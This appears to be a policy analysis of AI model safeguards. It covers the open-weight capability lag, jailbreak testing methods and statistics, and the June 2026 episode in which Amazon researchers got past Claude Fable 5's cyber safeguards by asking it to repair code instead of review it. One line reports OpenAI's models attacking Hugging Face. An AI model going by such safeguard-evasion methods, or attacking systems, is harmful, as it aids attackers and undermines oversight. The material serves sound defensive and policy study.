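This training can weaken refusals, as it can for someone who holds the weights, but the provider has more ways to respond. It can screen the examples, keep its classifiers running on requests and answers, and withdraw the altered model if something goes wrong. It should also test each altered copy for misuse, even when the customer is honest, because testing only the original model would not show how the altered one behaves. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small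 changes that seemed harmless, and point out that standard evaluations often miss this.

The other arrangement is distillation, which weight security does not prevent because the distiller needs only the model's answers. The provider has to detect it by monitoring traffic to the model.

How much a good defense against distillation slows competitors depends on how much they rely on distillation. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, leading American developers complained that Chinese companies were using distillation to copy their models. Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi considered distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it, and attributed many of the gains to the model's size, 2.8 trillion weights. If that is right, even a perfect defense against distillation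 would slow the makers of open-weight models but not stop them.

### How much time the safeguards buy

If open-weight models keep catching up, blocking a dangerous capability in a hosted model may only delay public access to it. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Saxe went further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that attackers could now run long hacking tasks out of sight. Saxe expected a black market in access to open-weight models to grow up around them. Defenders, meanwhile, had no access to Mythos.

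How strong this objection is depends on how long the delay is. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measured it in December 2026 using one fixed version of a general benchmark index. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3. The number rose because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

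The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts it at six to seven months.

| Who measured it | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
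| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking: short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking: long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

These figures are rough. Epoch AI and CAISI examined the same model a month apart, and their estimates still differed by two to three months. Published lags may also understate how far open-weight models trail. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. The direction of change is clearer. UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

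A few months can also make a large difference in what a model can complete. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders. The weights of GLM-5.3 became public at the end of August. On ExploitBench, the browser test, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, holding Mythos Preview back delayed public access to similar capability by between four and five months.

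Defenders used the delay to look for vulnerabilities in critical software. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's members found more than 10,000, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 can no longer use those that the maintainers have fixed. The delay also starts again with each new model. By the time an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had moved on to a stronger Mythos, and the safeguards were protecting its additional abilities. The safeguards do only delay attackers, but that isn't much of an objection as long as defenders use the delay.

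Even if defenders find a flaw early, though, a fix protects people only once they install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A head start of several months helps less if attackers can learn about the flaw from the published fix in the last weeks. The argument is also weaker for biology, where there is no quick equivalent of a software update. UK AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

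The head start does little for defenders who can't get help from the best models. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because closed models had failed to help it respond. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged the writer's team when it asked for a security scan of OpenWorker. Here the safety margin again hinders legitimate work, this time by the defenders who are supposed to be using the head start.

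### The case for open release

Open weights have other advantages that a hosted model can't fully match. According to UK AISI, which takes the risks seriously, an organization can run the model without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of UK AISI's own. Moonshot adds that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

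Evidence of serious harm is also thin so far. Nathan Lambert, who objected to the restrictions on Fable 5, wrote in *Interconnects* in April that fears about an open-weight Mythos were misguided. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the more than a month since its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is short and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer that would help anyone attribute the attack.

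The cost of running the largest models also deters some attackers. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialized processors, according to Tom's Hardware. But smaller models need less hardware. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

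Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case how open a release should be, based on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Z.ai took a small step in this direction. Because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. During those two weeks, Z.ai could still have changed the model for everyone or decided not to release it. It then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them.

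## Testing for jailbreaks before and after release

The provider of a hosted model can fix a weak safeguard at any time once someone has found the weakness. Testers differ in how much of the system they can see, how long they have, and what they try to make the model do, and their results can differ too. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas UK AISI had found at least one in every round of its own testing.

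### Who looks for jailbreaks

The developer's own staff have the most access and can start testing earliest. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse harmful requests. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get another model to complete a short hacking task, and it could return to an earlier point if the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%.

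OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a much larger search, in which the company spent more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI then tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. The 0% applies only to that attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

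Outside contractors bring their own methods and are more likely to question assumptions that internal teams may share with the colleagues who designed the safeguards. OpenAI gave four private firms access to GPT-5.6 for more than a month. The firms could read the reasoning of the model that evaluates suspicious conversations and see the classifiers' results as they worked. Real attackers can't see either, so the firms could find weak points faster than an attacker could.

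Anthropic's contractors mostly tested jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, instead of on Fable 5 itself. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, but needed five days to adapt its approach to the launch version of the safeguards. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed.

Bounty programs pay outsiders for successful attacks. They attract more people than a developer could hire, and these participants bring a wider range of ideas but often have less access. Anthropic's public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, drew about 100,000 attempts on the Opus 4.8 stand-in by June 5. These produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. A private competition on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants had no access to the programming interface,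 so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't go back after a block. Some bounties also limit who can take part. Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a "public" program that admits selected researchers by invitation and application.

CAISI and UK AISI can test models from several companies, often before release, and can check whether a method that worked on one model also works on another. In September 2025, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal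 one.

A developer can also withhold this early access. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its 5.1 models before releasing them in September 2026. The institute can still find problems in a released model, but by then people are already using it.

Partner companies use the model in their own products and security work, so they may notice failures in realistic tasks that a set of test questions would miss. They also know whom to contact at the developer. Researchers at Amazon, one such partner, found the bypass that Anthropic had to respond to in June.

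Independent researchers usually have the same access as any customer, but they can choose their own targets and publish without the developer's approval. Their claims can be hard to assess. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5 launched, but Anthropic said it was not a real one.

Once a model is in use, the provider can also look for jailbreaks in live traffic, which may include attacks that testers did not think to try. OpenAI's systems look for patterns across conversations and send accounts that pass a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. Software companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one abuser without cutting off the company's other users.

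This works only if the monitoring detects the misuse. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's real-time monitors caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. Someone who needs only one or two answers may never show a pattern of misuse.

### How testers measure robustness

Testers most often report the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. These are its scores for three models from November 2026:

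| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. But that success might be an answer to only one question, which is much less than a universal jailbreak would provide.

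The share also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, so about three-quarters would have had reason to think the models were secure. The success rate also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

UK AISI has often measured how many hours its team needs to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours. The team had still broken every model it had tested.

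Davies called this measure "pretty rough". It depends on the team's skill, tools and access, which all change over time. If a team's methods improve over a year, a new model that takes it seven hours to break is probably better protected than one that took it seven hours at the start of that year. Davies attributed most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

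Cost combines the price of each query with the number of attacks an attacker has to try before one works. It is easier to compare between models, provided the tester attacks all of them with the same tools. None of these metrics measures how much harm a jailbreak could do, and Anthropic proposes scoring that separately.

### FAR.AI's comparison

FAR.AI used cost to compare four hosted models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model.

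The requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous no matter who asked, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team tested in three stages. They first kept the attacks that worked on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then narrowed these to the ones that worked on at least half of 24 others. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

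| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The expert did better mostly by choosing techniques that tend to work. Both kinds of attack worked best against the same models in the same domains, so the expert was exploiting weaknesses that random search had also found.

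The $58 figure for Grok is the amount spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives it as the price of an attack that draws harmful information from Grok in every domain. In the technical report, however, it is the average price of an attack that is universal in at least one domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak of Grok in biology.

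The announcement also gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, while the technical report gives a second estimate of $206. The higher figure includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably and counts near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are more useful for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

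The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound and does not measure how strong Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is. The researchers give the same bound wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it cannot show which of the models that passed is harder to break.

The grading probably made the weaker models look somewhat safer than they are. FAR.AI used automated graders and checked them against human judgments of 600 responses. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If they missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal.

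In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%. They can't have been spread that evenly, because FAR.AI found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the misses make finding none for Grok 4.5 weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

This problem casts less doubt on the results for Claude and GPT, because the researchers reviewed 200 responses from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by hand and found no real jailbreaks that the graders had missed. For all models, they checked whether harmful answers were relevant and specific enough to act on, but not whether they were accurate.

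### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. But UK AISI had found one within six hours in April, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS. FAR.AI's and UK AISI's results also differ for newer models.

| Model | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak within six hours | No universal jailbreak |
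| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single cyber requests within a few hours, partly extended to longer tasks after about two more days | No universal jailbreak |

The most important difference is probably that UK AISI's testers could change their attacks in response to the model's behavior, while FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost much more to run, though they acknowledge these can be especially effective against the strongest models.

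UK AISI also had more information about GPT-5.6 Sol. Like OpenAI's contractors, its testers could see the classifiers' verdicts and the reasoning of the model that checks conversations, and they had the exact wording of the rules it applies. A jailbreak that takes hours to find with this help could take an outsider much longer. The weakness is still real, because an outsider who found the same jailbreak could use it too.

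The safeguards also changed between the tests. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 the following week. By then, Fable 5 had the classifier that Anthropic trained in response to Amazon's report. Some attacks that worked for UK AISI might therefore have failed for FAR.AI. But UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up similar jailbreaks, so the fixes alone probably don't explain the gap.

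Testers also set different goals. FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat, while UK AISI also tried to make the models carry out long hacking tasks using software tools. UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol worked on these tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. With Fable 5, UK AISI sometimes got the model to carry out several harmful steps, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

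When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, UK AISI and others had found no universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). The claim is defensible because UK AISI had not reliably unblocked the long tasks. Someone who cared mainly about answers to single questions could reasonably have described the same findings less favorably. UK AISI was also still testing at launch and modifying its attack to work on longer tasks.

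UK AISI had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It warned against using the hours it spent to compare the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table is not evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break.

How hard a model is to jailbreak can depend as much on the subject of the requests as on the attacker. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Companies put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a model can resist experts on those subjects and still produce something embarrassing on the day it is released.

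That may explain two results for Fable 5 that seem to conflict. Hall (2026) wrote in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bounty company 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The count was 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. But an Anthropic partner tried 30 public jailbreaks with harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. The partner tested only the subject that Anthropic's new classifiers guard most closely, and the two sets of jailbreaks may have overlapped little.

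### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

A tester who finds no universal jailbreaks can still calculate an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,500 attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^1,500. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.2%, so after 1,500 failures the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.2%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

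This is enough to show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the other two models in this test. Grok 4.5 failed against 448 of the same 1,500 attacks, and a difference that large can't be due to chance.

The result doesn't show that no jailbreak exists, even among the combinations FAR.AI could have tried. Taken alone, the 1,000 random attacks suggest that at most about 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks. Since there are more than 100 million possible combinations, as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks without making the result surprising.

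Finding no successful jailbreaks in one batch of attempts also doesn't guarantee that the next batch will fail. If the true success rate were 0.1%, there would be a 22% chance of finding none in 1,500 attempts. Someone who then tried another 1,500 would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

The 0.2% limit may also be too low, because FAR.AI's attacks were not fully independent. They reused 67 techniques, and the expert deliberately chose many of them repeatedly. If the 1,500 attacks gave only as much information as 150 independent ones, the limit would be about 2%.

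The calculation is least useful against an attacker who adapts, because it assumes that the chance of success is the same on every attempt. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The number of failed attempts then matters less than how long skilled people kept trying and what they could see. Anthropic, for example, did not expect Fable 5's cyber classifiers to be perfect, but did expect them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

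## When a trusted tester reports a jailbreak: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. Amazon was a trusted tester, an outside party whose findings both Anthropic and the government had reason to believe. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied much of its computing power, and was among the first Project Glasswing partners. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials what the researchers had found, and the next day Anthropic switched the model off for everyone.

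### June 9 to 11: the release and the first warnings

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos when Fable 5 came out on Tuesday, June 9. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over this. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the access without any such threat.

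The government knew about Fable before its release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, who said Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. An administration official later complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said openly at launch that it did not expect perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

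It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

On Thursday, June 11, Jassy brought up his researchers' findings on a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which does not name them.

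Accounts conflict on whom Amazon told first. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic and that Jassy spoke with officials afterwards. Three days earlier, their colleague Kahn (2026) had written in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a different account from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, who said the government received the warning and then notified Anthropic.

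Both versions could be true if Amazon's researchers told their contacts at Anthropic and officials separately told its chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of these accounts gives the time when Amazon notified Anthropic. Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic can't have had much longer than that to respond before the government became involved.

### June 12: the ultimatum and the letter

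The two sides also describe Friday, June 12, differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early that day, trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The call cited a national security threat but gave no further details. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* places the 90-minute deadline after the formal order, which came at about 5:20 p.m. The 1 p.m. account is more likely, since Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the order.

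Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei that day at President Trump's direction and told him to expect a letter, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. He issued the order under export law, though lawyers doubt that this law covers a hosted model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers by about 10 p.m.

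When Amodei called back to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says the company had received only verbal evidence from the government and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

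The most serious conflict is over whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks wrote on X the next day that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Sacks's account was secondhand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he introduced it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government.

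Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Fable remained available until the letter came. Whether that counts as refusing to fix it depends on what officials asked for and how long they allowed. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so if that was the deadline, withdrawing Fable was the only sure way to meet it.

### June 13 to July 1: negotiation and return

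Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a way to judge when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to prove it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency considered its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes.

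On June 26, Lutnick lifted Mythos 5's license requirement for approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organizations included only US ones, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

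Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable on July 1, more than 18 days after switching it off. Mythos came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve Mythos's users by name but not Fable's.

### What Amazon's report showed

Most public detail about the report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert Anthropic showed it to. Moussouris runs Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes.

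Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* reports that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then turned its output into scripts through several manual steps.

Moussouris says these scripts tested whether the repairs worked, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw. Both may be describing the same thing, because a common way to test a security repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. A script that does this also shows how to attack an unrepaired copy of the software. It isn't clear how much of that code came from Fable and how much from the researchers.

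Officials seem to have had a more alarming picture. Sources told Axios that the report showed how to reach portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything like that. Kahn points out that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, finding several vulnerabilities by itself and combining them into an attack.

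### Why officials had reason to worry

Much of the alarm came from Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, whose first version it had held back from the public. Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges that UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's case for offering the same model to the public, under the name Fable 5, depended on its safeguards.

An official who hears that someone has bypassed one of those safeguards can reasonably ask what else might get through, and on the day after Jassy's call, nobody could have been sure. UK AISI had also found a way to get Fable to comply with single hacking requests, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

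In his post on X, reported by New Kerala (2026), Sacks said he could not see how Anthropic could deny that a "jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon" was serious when the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. He added that neither the trusted partner nor the government agreed with Anthropic that the problem was minor. In his view, Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product online over safety. He said the administration had acted reluctantly, wanted Fable back once Anthropic fixed the problem, and was not continuing its earlier dispute with the company over military uses of Claude.

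A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, Anthropic had moved to fix it or pause access.

Officials may also have had a reason to act that had little to do with Amazon. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how officials came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. According to Nolan, the suspicion was that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, which would make Amazon's discovery much more urgent. Albergotti's article mentions only access to Mythos.

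Sacks, Anthropic and Moussouris were partly answering different questions. Sacks discussed what Fable's safeguards protect, Anthropic discussed what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, and Moussouris discussed what defenders need. Whether the researchers got past a safeguard is a separate question from whether they reached an ability that only Fable had, and neither answer settles whether the government should have forced the model offline.

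### Did the researchers get past a safeguard?

The researchers did jailbreak Fable in the ordinary sense. Fable refused to look for the flaws, then found them when the researchers gave it a different task. On June 12, Anthropic officials told the administration that Amazon's result did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems. But by June 30, the company was calling the technique a method of bypassing the safeguards and had trained a new classifier to block it.

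Moussouris denies that it was a bypass, but her argument is mainly about what the safeguards ought to block. Defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she considers help with this the most valuable thing an AI model can offer them. She also wrote that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only make the model less useful for defense.

Moussouris was partly right about the fix. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms. After Fable returned, she argued that bugs do not disappear just because a model's safeguards make them harder to find.

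The dispute exposed an awkward boundary in Anthropic's safeguards, which blocked requests to find vulnerabilities but let Fable repair code, even though deliberately repairing a flaw requires finding it first. Anthropic has since moved toward Moussouris's position. Under the rules it introduced with Fable 5.1, users may ask directly for most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June, but not for the exploit demonstration.

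### Was the capability unique to Fable?

On June 12, Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It published a fuller retest on June 30, in which many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic also asked eight models to reproduce the one exploit demonstration, and all eight did. Five were Claude models: three versions of Opus (4.6 to 4.8), Sonnet 4.6, and Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. The other three were Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.7 is an open-weight model, so no order to Anthropic or any other American company could have stopped attackers from using it.

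This is good evidence that what the researchers obtained was not unique to Fable. It comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back and did not publish how many attempts each model had or how much help the testers gave. But the test included two of its competitors' models, and the result fits an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that other models could review code similarly. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed, so the letter is evidence about the other models more than about the report.

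The retest can't show how well the technique might have worked on harder targets. The flaws were either publicly known or planted, and Anthropic described the ones it had reviewed by June 12 as relatively simple. Every model passed, from Haiku up to Fable, so the test was too easy to reveal differences between them. If Amazon's technique also worked on difficult, undiscovered flaws, attackers could have gained help that Haiku couldn't give them.

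thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment that would settle this. The testers would take valuable, real code with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it with Fable, using Amazon's technique, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the person using Fable did better, the technique would have released some of the ability that Anthropic meant to withhold.

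Neither side has produced a result like that. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no Mythos-level capabilities, which is accurate for everything in the report as people have described it. No public evidence supports the administration's broader claim that the jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon.

### Was forcing the models offline proportionate?

Officials had some grounds for acting quickly. They had known about the problem for about a day and could not tell whether the technique would work on something worse. A short suspension of Fable while government testers tried the technique on harder code would have been easy to defend, even if it proved unnecessary.

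The order went well beyond that by also covering Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so they gained nothing from a way around Fable's. Taking Mythos away from all of them stopped defensive work and did not block the jailbreak. If officials' real concern was Chinese access to Mythos, they could have asked Anthropic to remove particular organizations, as it had already done with the telecommunications company.

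The order also shut out people who could have helped. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, objecting that it banned even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. thezvi pointed out that it excluded UK AISI, one of the testers best placed to determine the extent of the jailbreak.

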